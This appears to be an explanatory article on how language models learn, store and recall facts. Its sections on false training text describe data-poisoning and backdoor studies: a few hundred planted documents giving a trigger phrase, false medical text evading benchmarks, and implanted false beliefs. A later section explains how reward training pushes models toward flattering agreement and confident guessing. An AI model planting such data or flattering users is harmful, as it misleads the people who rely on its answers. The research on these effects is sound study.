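No fixed number of appearances ensures that a model knows a fact, because it can answer a question correctly at one point in training and incorrectly after training on more text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore treats recall as a curve over the number of encounters rather than a single threshold. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for following facts through pretraining, confirms that models recall frequent facts better, but also that frequency alone does not determine what they learn and forget. When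 a fact first appears in training may also matter.

Developers can make a fact appear more often in training data by having a model rewrite documents they already have. The kind of rewriting seems to matter. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on two sets of documents about invented facts. One set paraphrased a single description of each fact, while the other presented the fact in different kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Models trained on the varied documents were considerably better at using the fact in related tasks.

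Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference to whether a model could answer it, but asking for the fact in the opposite direction from the original text usually did. If recall depends on the contexts in which a fact appeared during training, then training on the fact in new contexts should help more than training on reworded versions of it.

### When some of the text is wrong

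Pretraining does not reward truth as such, but a model may still learn correct answers from it. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so if the errors in the training text are unrelated to each other, the right answer may be the most common.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested small models trained on contradictory text. At 86 million parameters, the correct completion received 59 percent of the probability, with the rest spread over all the possible errors. This preference for the truth generally disappeared when the false text followed a single coherent rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also failed to filter out falsehoods that varied but that they could learn to predict. The models were small and the texts artificial, and one simple false rule produced a different result for reasons that remain unclear. Still, the pattern makes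 sense, because a consistent falsehood is as easy to predict as a truth. It also suggests that filters for training text should look for consistent errors, since an outdated drug dose copied across hundreds of pages probably does more damage than hundreds of unrelated mistakes.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of false training text in a realistic medical setting. They simulated a deliberate attack by inserting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health research agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that when the false material made up 0.001 percent of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent, while scores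 on standard language benchmarks did not change.

In a training text of a trillion tokens, 0.001 percent is 10 million tokens. If all of them concern a few treatments, they may be a substantial part of the model's training data on those treatments. The unchanged benchmark scores are the more worrying result for a developer, because the usual tests would have given no warning. In an article from NYU Langone, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team ran the study, attributes the weakness to how heavily language models rely on unverified training data.

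Alber and colleagues' remedy checks the model's output rather than changing its training text. It uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of medical concepts and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The system flags an answer if the graph does not support the relations asserted in it. The review reports that this caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and that 81.3 percent of the flagged answers were harmful. Its combined score of 85.7 percent implies that the second figure is closer to 80, but either way about one flag in five was a false alarm. This kind of check also depends on a reliable database for the subject, which exists for drugs and diseases but not for most of what people ask about.

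Strictly filtering the training text to keep only well-corroborated statements will remove many falsehoods, but it will also remove true facts that appear on only one page. Models already have the most trouble with these facts.

### Planting a behaviour and planting a belief

The medical study measured planted text as a share of the training data, but for some attacks the number of planted documents needed stays about the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents planted to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. A few hundred of these documents were enough at every size,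 even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This is probably because the model learns what follows the phrase only from documents that contain it. If all of those documents were planted, adding another trillion tokens of ordinary text gives the model no counterexamples.

The effect of planting false text in training data depends on that text's share of everything written on the subject, so obscure subjects are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose that 100 planted documents give a wrong answer to a question that 10,000 accurate documents answer correctly. A model that matched these frequencies would give the wrong answer about 1 percent of the time. If there were only five accurate documents, it would give the wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. Real models do not follow frequencies this exactly, and they may treat some sources as more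 credible than others.

The experiment on planted behaviour therefore provides little evidence about how many documents it would take to make a model wrong about vaccines. Anthropic also cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Post-training may also remove some planted behaviours.

Studies differ on what counts as planting a belief in a model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief minimally, as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. Slocum and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an implanted fact should affect related tasks, persist when challenged, and resemble genuine knowledge in the model's internal activations.

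In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already completed post-training, on 40,000 documents about each of several false claims, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model could then use the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven. For most of the 24 claims, the trained models kept to the false version even when they were told to reason from first principles or when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate.

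False claims that conflict with basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance applied that rule when solving physics problems, but could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. These experiments show that training can make a model thoroughly adopt plausible falsehoods, but half of the text in this stage of training was about the false fact, so they do not show that a small amount of false text has the same effect.

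Training a model on truthful documents may not undo the effects of earlier training on false ones. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents that contained no trigger phrase, then tested both the models' direct answers and the decisions that depended on them. In a game where choosing the right card required knowledge of capital cities, later training on truthful documents restored the right answers but not the right choices. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. After correction, some models no longer gave the inflated number of arrests but still asserted that the police had arrested people for arson. A developer who asked only for the number would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked. The misleading wording led models to make the arson claim even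 when the number in the training text stayed at 24.

### Text written by models

Language models generate a growing part of the web, and future models will train on this text. Doing so could degrade those models, an outcome known as model collapse. The argument for this is easiest to see in a closed loop, where each model trains only on the previous model's output.

Suppose the first model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly and writes a new text of the same length. A fact that appeared once in the original will appear once in the new text on average, but by chance it may appear twice or, with a probability of about 1/e (37 percent), not at all. If it is missing, no later model can recover it. If each later model is trained on the previous model's text in the same way, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73 percent after five rounds and 84 percent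 after ten. A fact that started with ten appearances has only an 18 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Common knowledge therefore lasts much longer than rare knowledge, and the models' output becomes less varied even though no single round introduces any bias.

Real models also add false statements to the text used to train later models. Some of these errors are inconsistent, as when a model guesses random birthdays for an unknown person. Models seem worst at ignoring consistent errors, which enter the training text when many copies of a model give the same wrong answer.

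Developers can keep the original human text and add model-written text to it, instead of training each model only on the previous model's output. Every fact in the original is then still there for the next model to learn. The added text may make rare facts a smaller share of the data, but they can no longer disappear by chance. Filtering can remove false statements if developers have some way to recognise them. Both remedies are easier to apply to an archive collected before language models were common than to this year's web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a person wrote.

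How training text is produced also matters. A model writing from its weights alone cannot add a fact it does not have, but a model rewriting a reliable document can present the document's facts in new forms, which should make them easier to recall. Slocum and colleagues taught false facts very effectively using documents written by a language model, and there is no obvious reason why this would work less well for true facts.

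### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5 in November 2025, more than a year after its September 2024 cutoff. Without retrieval, a model has no evidence about events after its cutoff.

Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about events for years afterwards. This matters most for facts that change. China was the world's most populous country for decades, until India overtook it in 2023. The training data for a model with a cutoff shortly after that would contain the old answer far more often than the new one, and the training objective does not favour later statements over earlier ones.

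Models often fail to indicate that a question concerns events after their training cutoff. Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about such events before giving it any additional training, and it declined to answer for this reason only about half the time. When it did answer, it often favoured the version in which the event had not happened. Most of the real events in the test were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model's answers were reasonable guesses from old evidence. DeepSeek's late date for the start of Starmer's premiership in the Full Fact test looks like the same kind of mistake.

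The simplest remedy is to put the new fact in the prompt, but a model can still give the old one if it appeared often in the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradict a memorised fact, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Larger models were more likely to keep to the memorised answer, as were models asked about more frequent subjects, though model families differed considerably. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose to the prompt also changed the outcome substantially. Keeping to the memorised answer is sensible when the prompt is false, but it causes an error when the prompt contains this year's correct figure and the model has memorised last year's.

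### Labelling documents by source

In ordinary pretraining, a model receives the same input whether a sentence comes from a medical journal or an anonymous forum. Developers know which website each document came from and can keep that information in the training text.

Allen-Zhu and Li, who study how models store facts by training them on artificial biographies, proposed starting each training document with the domain name of its website. In their experiments, this helped models retain facts from useful documents mixed with junk. The model still predicts the next token, but it can now learn which domains tend to contain facts worth storing and which contain mostly noise, without anyone labeling them.

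Slocum and colleagues used a cruder label to keep a model trained on documents about a false fact from bringing it up in answers to unrelated questions. They put the same marker at the start of every such document and added ordinary web pages without it. Without these two steps, the model kept bringing up the false fact. The marker presumably helps the model learn that such text belongs to a particular context, but the test does not separate its effect from that of the added web pages.

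Source-aware training tries to make a model cite the source of its answer. Developers attach an identifier to each document during pretraining, then fine-tune the model on examples that pair an answer with the identifier of the document that supports it. A reader could then look up the document, which would make an answer from the model's weights alone much easier to check.

But the model also recalls the identifier from its weights, and it may recall the wrong one or invent one. Citing scholarly work is a natural version of the same task, and Smith and colleagues found that models do it least reliably on rare topics, where readers are likely to need the source most. The identifier is useful only if someone looks up the document and finds the claim in it.

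### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Another way to find a source is to search for it after the model has answered. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. It searches the training text for passages that match parts of the answer word for word and shows them next to the answer. Outsiders cannot build such a tool for most commercial models because the developers do not publish the training text.

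A word-for-word match between an answer and a passage in the training text doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, any one of which could have been left out without changing the answer. A word-for-word search can also miss the real source, for example if the model learned the energy content of coal coke from a table that shares no long run of words with its answer.

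*LMEnt* avoids part of this problem by recording where each person, place or thing is mentioned, which gives more accurate counts of how often a fact appears than searching for strings of text. These counts still don't establish a cause. In Kandpal and colleagues' sample, about 40 percent of the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer contained nothing relevant to the question.

To show that particular documents caused an answer, researchers would have to remove them and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Doing this for each answer from a large model would be far too expensive. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because a matching passage in a reliable document is good evidence for the claim even if the model learned it elsewhere. If the document is unreliable, the match may show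 only that the training text already contained the falsehood.

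## How a model's architecture stores and recalls facts

After training, a model keeps only its weights, not its training text, and nothing in the weights marks which ones hold a given fact. The architecture affects how many facts the weights can hold. It also affects which questions the model can answer, because a model may recall a fact for one question and fail on another that needs the same fact.

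### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the input as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vectors, which accumulate information as they pass through the layers.

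Suppose the input is "Dante Alighieri was born in the city of". The name probably takes up several tokens, and attention in the lower layers gathers them at the last one. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers then add what the weights associate with that name. In simplified form, each of them computes:

output = Σ max(0, *kᵢ* · *x*) *vᵢ*

Here *x* is the incoming vector, and *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are vectors of weights. The better *x* matches the pattern *kᵢ*, the more of *vᵢ* the layer adds. After several layers, the vector at the end of the name carries information about Dante's nationality, occupation and birthplace. Attention at the final token, "of", selects the birthplace and copies it into that token's vector. The output layer then compares the resulting vector with one for each token in the vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities, with "Florence" at or near the top.

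The same steps explain why wrong answers tend to be plausible. An unfamiliar Italian name still matches the general patterns for Italian names, so the most probable output is an Italian city.

Researchers investigate where a model stores facts by changing its internal vectors and observing the effect on its answers. In one common test, they scramble the subject's name until the model fails, then restore one vector at a time to see which brings back the right answer. Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the end of the name has the largest effect. But a transformer can store facts without feed-forward parts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained some models without them, and with enough training these stored almost as much as models that had them.

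### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information models store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. Software drew each person's details at random, so the number of options determines how much information the biographies contain. A birth date has 67,200 possible values (12 months × 28 days × 200 years), so it holds about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200). Adding a birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun brings the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then used how well a trained model predicted these details to calculate the minimum amount of information it had stored.

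Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, provided that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, though not necessarily in the same words. The table shows how other conditions changed this result and what each would mean for a model with eight billion parameters. Values marked ≈ follow from the ratios Allen-Zhu and Li give.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
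|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 16 billion bits |
| The same, weights rounded to 8 bits each | 2 | 16 billion |
| The same, weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 5.6 billion |
| 1,000 appearances, mixture of 32 experts | ≈ 1.5 | ≈ 12 billion |
| 100 appearances | 1 | 8 billion |
| 100 appearances, seven junk tokens per useful token | ≈ 0.05 | ≈ 0.4 billion |
| The same, with a marker before each useful text | ≈ 0.5 | ≈ 4 billion |

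Developers often round a finished model's weights so that it can run on cheaper hardware. In this test, rounding to 8 bits lost none of the stored information, but rounding to 4 bits lost about two-thirds of it. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. The mixture-of-experts model in the table used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time and still stored nearly as much as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

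At 2 bits per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model has room for a billion birth dates. That is far more than the number of people anyone writes about, so limited capacity cannot be the main reason such a model fails on a birthday that appeared once. The number of appearances matters more. In the junk condition, the model stored almost none of the facts that appeared 100 times. When facts appeared 1,000 times, junk reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3 relative to 100 appearances without junk. Ordinary web text is presumably closer to the junk condition than to a clean set of biographies, and a fact that appears once is far outside the range of these experiments.

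The experiments also used small models. Their largest set of biographies, covering 20 million people, contains about a billion bits, which half a billion parameters could hold. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but this depends on their belief that 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is not settled either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits for models of the same general type.

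A model's capacity is too limited to store everything. The same paper cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the 2023 model GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time.

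In the recall steps described above, the model starts from the name in the question and retrieves what its weights associate with that name. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club". Training on it makes the model more likely to add the Boardwalk to its vector for Oasis, but does little to make it add Oasis to its vector for the Boardwalk. A user who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk needs the second association. People ask such questions when they remember the details of something and want its name.

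Calderon and colleagues found that the model did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when it chose from several options. They conclude that the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it. This is right for the fact as the training text stated it, such as that Oasis first played at a particular club. The result is weaker evidence that the model also stored a link from the club to the band, because when Oasis is among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and match that with the question.

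Writing intermediate text probably helps in a similar way, since the model can list candidate bands and check each one. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. Across the models, writing intermediate text let them recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reverse questions. Search Engine Journal's *Google*, an article on the study, gives slightly different figures and reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still missed 11 to 12 percent of the facts.

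Developers can also add the missing direction to the training text. Slides from the *Physics of Language Models* series suggest having a model rewrite documents so that facts also appear in reverse, or adding line numbers to important documents. For example, GPT-4 can find the preceding verse in the Bible by recalling the current verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. A comment on *LLMs trained on A is B fail to learn B is A*, a post about the original discovery, cites two 2024 papers in which training on reversed text made the reversal curse much weaker.

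Queen and Zou classify the reversal curse as weakened in current models, which by their definition means more than a fifth of the original effect remains.

### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require a model to recall one fact and use it to find another. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested this with invented people and real places. In one example, a model learns which bridge Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at. It is then asked for a property of "the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works", and it already learned that property in pretraining.

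After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, the model answered 17 percent of 1,380 such questions correctly when it had to reply immediately. When the question named the bridge, it answered about two-thirds correctly, so it had often stored the second fact but failed to use it. Results can be even worse when both facts are new. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned pairs of fictional facts perfectly, but without intermediate text it answered none of the questions that combined them.

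A likely reason is that each token passes through the layers only once, from bottom to top. By the time the middle layers have identified the bridge, the vector may already have passed the layers that hold facts about it. Writing out intermediate steps helps so much because the bridge's name then becomes a new token, which goes through every layer from the start.

The model may also fail because of how it represents the bridge, which is the answer to the first step. The vector it computes for the bridge may not resemble the one it forms when it reads the bridge's name, and its later layers learned to work with names that appear in text. The method proposed in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* trains each new fact so that the two vectors are similar. It was the only method tested on this benchmark that improved the results; two other additions to the training loss left accuracy at 16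 to 22 percent.

Two-step questions can be hard for language models even when the prompt contains every fact needed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu's series, tested models with eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave someone's birth year, three stated that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining two of the others. No model reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time. Rewording the prompt or arranging the layers in several other ways made no difference.

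But this is not a fixed limit of transformers. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that leading models, which are larger and have had extensive post-training, reliably follow chains of five or six steps without intermediate text. That test appears to supply the data in the prompt, so it does not show that the models can link as many facts from their own weights. Queen and Zou class this failure, too, as weakened. When a question takes two steps, it is better to ask for the intermediate fact as well, which also gives a reader something to check.

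### Letters hidden inside tokens

A model receives each token as a number from its vocabulary, so a word such as "strawberry" reaches it as one or more numbers, not as letters. The model therefore has to learn each token's spelling as a separate fact, which ordinary text seldom states. To count the letter r, the model must recall the spelling of every token in the word and keep a total. Writing the word out one letter at a time makes this much easier because each letter then becomes its own token.

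Queen and Zou classify letter counting as expired, and it is the only one of the three failures to have largely disappeared. This may be because a model's vocabulary is a fixed list, so developers can easily generate training examples that spell out every token, whereas they cannot cover every pair of facts that someone might want to combine.

### What more parameters improve

If storage grows in proportion to parameters, test scores grow more slowly, because many test questions concern facts that small models already have. Allen-Zhu and Li compare two early LLaMA models on a test of world knowledge, where the model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6 percent and the one with seven billion scored 48.9 percent. They caution that this does not mean the larger model stored only 30 percent more knowledge.

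Greater size can help a model learn facts even when a smaller model has enough capacity to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 comparison in which models with seven billion parameters acquired facts from training much more effectively than models with one billion. A larger model may therefore learn a fact from fewer appearances in the training data.

The link between model size and factual accuracy is strong enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses accuracy to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. But these estimates are unreliable because the scoring code inflated the results of small models, and about a tenth of the questions, mostly hard ones, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems makes the estimated sizes of leading models much smaller.

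Accuracy also depends on recall, and Calderon and colleagues found that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily being better at recalling them.

The hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions a model gets right, follows size less closely. In the AA-Omniscience results of November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had low accuracy and a low hallucination rate, and a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer, larger open model. The open models gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 did well on tests of general ability but had high hallucination rates.

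Adding parameters lets a model answer more questions correctly, but the hallucination rate covers only the harder questions it still does not answer correctly. On those questions, the rate depends on whether the model detects that it lacks the answer and whether post-training has taught it to decline. A larger model may also have more related information to use in producing a convincing guess.

A model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily more reliable when it does answer. In the same test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 16 percent accuracy and a 26 percent hallucination rate, while GPT-5 had 39 and 81 percent. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it declined more often. When the models did answer, Haiku was right about 42 percent of the time and GPT-5 about 44 percent (calculated here, excluding partial answers).

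### Memories separate from the rest of the network

In an ordinary transformer, the weights that store facts also serve other purposes. Several designs store facts separately, partly so that developers can add storage without adding much computation.

A memory layer replaces the feed-forward part of some of a model's layers with a large table of keys and values. It converts the token's current vector into a query, finds the few keys that match the query best, and adds a weighted sum of their values to the vector. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so each key consists of two halves, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of 1,000 halves give a million possible keys, but the layer needs only 2,000 comparisons to find the best halves in each list, and the best keys must be combinations of those.

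Researchers at Meta found that models with memory layers outperformed ordinary and mixture-of-experts models for the same computation, with the largest gains on factual questions. Developers can see which memory entries the model used for an answer, but each entry's value is a vector of learned numbers, and one fact may be spread over several entries that also serve other facts. To correct a fact, developers have to retrain those entries. This should disturb other knowledge less than training the entire network would, since most entries stay unchanged.

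DeepSeek's Engram (2026) uses short sequences of tokens, instead of internal vectors, as lookup keys. A fixed formula called a hash function converts the tokens of a phrase such as "coal coke" into addresses in a table, and the model retrieves the learned vectors stored there. A gate then compares these vectors with the model's current vector and reduces their influence if they do not suit the context. The addresses depend only on the text, so the software can compute them in advance and keep the table in cheaper memory than the rest of the model needs.

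DeepSeek compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and the same computation per token. Engram did better on factual questions and reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct common phrases. When DeepSeek switched the table off, the model lost far more of its factual knowledge than of its reading comprehension, so the table evidently held much of that knowledge. The table is still hard to inspect or correct. A developer can find the addresses for "coal coke", but the entries are vectors, unrelated phrases can share an address, and the figure of 24.8 may also depend on other weights.

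Limited-memory language models, which researchers at Cornell University proposed in 2025, keep facts in a readable database. Before pretraining, software marks factual statements in the training text and stores each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Dante Alighieri, birthplace, Florence". It then inserts a lookup request just before the value in the text. The pretraining loss excludes the value, so the model learns to generate lookup requests for facts such as birthplaces and birthdays, and training does not reward it for memorising them or for spreading its probability over 365 possible birthdays. When the model later answers a question, it writes a request with the entity and the relation, and the database returns the value.

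In the Cornell tests, small models trained this way were competitive with much larger ordinary models on factual tasks. The researchers could also make a model lose a fact by deleting its entry, with little effect on its other abilities. Of the three designs, only this one lets a reader check a stored fact directly, because the request and the returned row are both plain text. The row may still be wrong, and the model can write a bad request or get the row for someone with a similar name. The design suits facts that fit into a short row, while a system that retrieves whole documents is better for longer material, such as an explanation of why a treaty failed.

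### Editing facts in the weights

Models already in use mostly have no such database, so researchers have developed ways to change single facts in the weights. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a feed-forward matrix *W* as a table. It takes the vector *k* that represents the subject at a middle layer, and calculates the output *v* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix:

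*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ, where *u*ᵀ*k* = 1

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edit works for that subject. But for another subject, with vector *k₂*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*k₂*. ROME sets *u* to keep this shift small for typical text, but the shift cannot be zero for every subject, because there are far more subjects than the matrix has dimensions. One edit may do no noticeable harm, but the shifts add up over many edits and can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

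The edit may also change too little. Suppose a developer edits a model to name Andy Burnham instead of Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister. The change applies to the vector for the office. A question about Burnham's job starts from a different vector, so the model may still give his old one. To answer where the prime minister went to school, the model has to combine the new fact with another, a task on which ordinary fine-tuning on new facts did so badly. Tian and Rizoiu's attempts to correct false beliefs by further training left a similar gap between a model's answers and its choices.

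With a limited-memory model, the developer would change the row for the office and could read it afterwards. When asked where the new prime minister went to school, the model would then use Burnham's name, provided it looked up the office first. Other rows that depend on the change, such as the one for Burnham's current job, would also have to be corrected, but the developer can find them by searching the database. After editing a model's weights, a developer can only ask the model more questions and see which answers have changed.

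## How fine-tuning and human preferences change what a model asserts

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Post-training adds few, but it largely determines which questions the model answers, how confidently it answers them, and whether it keeps to an answer when a user disagrees. It can also lead the model to make claims that go beyond what it has learned, if the fine-tuning examples contain facts that are missing from the model's weights or if reinforcement learning rewards answers because people like them.

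### Example answers the model could not have known

The people or models that write example answers for fine-tuning usually don't check which facts the base model has stored. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an example contains a fact the model lacks. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model from 2023, and short questions generated from Wikidata.

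They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded a top answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. A question counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. The other three categories depended on how often the top answer was right.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions paired with correct answers. The table shows the results of training only on unknown questions. The last two columns give the model's accuracy on new questions at the best point in training (usually after five to ten passes through the examples) and after 50 passes.

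| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

After 50 passes, the model failed on more than 40% of the questions in the top row, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt.

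The damage came late because the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. In sets that mixed the two, accuracy on new questions peaked when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference up to that point, but a large difference after 50 passes. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

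If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about four points. The measured drop was from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning set. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general habit of answering without any basis in its knowledge. Memorising new facts may also, or instead, disturb the weights that hold old ones, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes the effect with a "forgetting law".

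Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or by removing the unknown examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team matched its fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining. Training on "maybe known" questions gave higher overall accuracy (43.6 percent) than training on only the best-known facts, labeled "highly known" (40.5 percent), apparently because the model got practice at recalling facts it held less firmly.

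These results come from one model and one-line answers. They also don't rule out teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues did so with 40,000 documents per claim, whereas here each fact appeared in a single question and answer.

### What the model copies

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain more precisely how fine-tuning teaches a model to hallucinate. If the model's weights don't link a fine-tuning question to its answer, the model can still reduce its training loss by matching the overall mix of answers to such questions. It then bases its answer on that mix when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

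One test of this used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the trained model split its probability between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

A second experiment used open trivia questions and three sets of training labels. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question increasingly declined to answer instead. The third model was trained on as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. So the number of abstentions in the training data matters less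 than whether they fall on questions the model cannot answer.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

One possible remedy, often called refusal tuning, starts by testing the base model on each training question. Developers keep the correct answer where the model can produce it, replace the other answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. Zhang and colleagues proposed an early version, R-Tuning, in 2023.

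Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a training set in which half the questions were ones the model could not already answer. The table gives results per 100 test questions, calculated from their accuracy figures for the best point in training.

| Answer given to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 | −14 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 | 14 |

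Refusal tuning prevented about 35 wrong answers, but it also made the model refuse about seven questions it would have answered correctly, or roughly one in six of its correct answers. The tuned model also held up better under long training. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 percent, although it answered slightly fewer of them.

The number of needless refusals depends on how developers decide which questions the model knows. Here a question counted as known if even one of 170 answers was right, which is generous. A stricter rule would turn more of the model's uncertain answers into refusals, some of them needless. The labels also suit only the model that developers tested. Reusing them to train a larger model will teach it to decline questions it could have answered.

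Long answers are harder to relabel. A biography of a little-known person should include what the model knows and leave out the rest, so someone has to write a different target text for each model. Kang and colleagues point out that this is expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it needs only a score for each answer. Kang and colleagues got a similar shift towards abstaining with rewards that penalised errors more than abstentions.

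### What a reward model learns from raters

For most requests there is no answer key to compute such a score from. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the standard form, it gives each answer a number *r*, and:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here σ is the same function as in Smith and colleagues' formula for reference quality, and it turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, training carried to its optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by:

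e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Fine-tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, and raters choose the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, fine-tuning raises the odds of agreement from 1:1 to about 58:1, so the model agrees 98 percent of the time.

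Raters can judge an answer only by what they notice. Someone who doesn't know a minor politician's birthday will probably prefer an answer with an exact date to "I don't know", and may never find out if the date is wrong. Extra detail also makes raters more likely to favor an answer, because each added claim makes it look more informative and few raters will check every claim.

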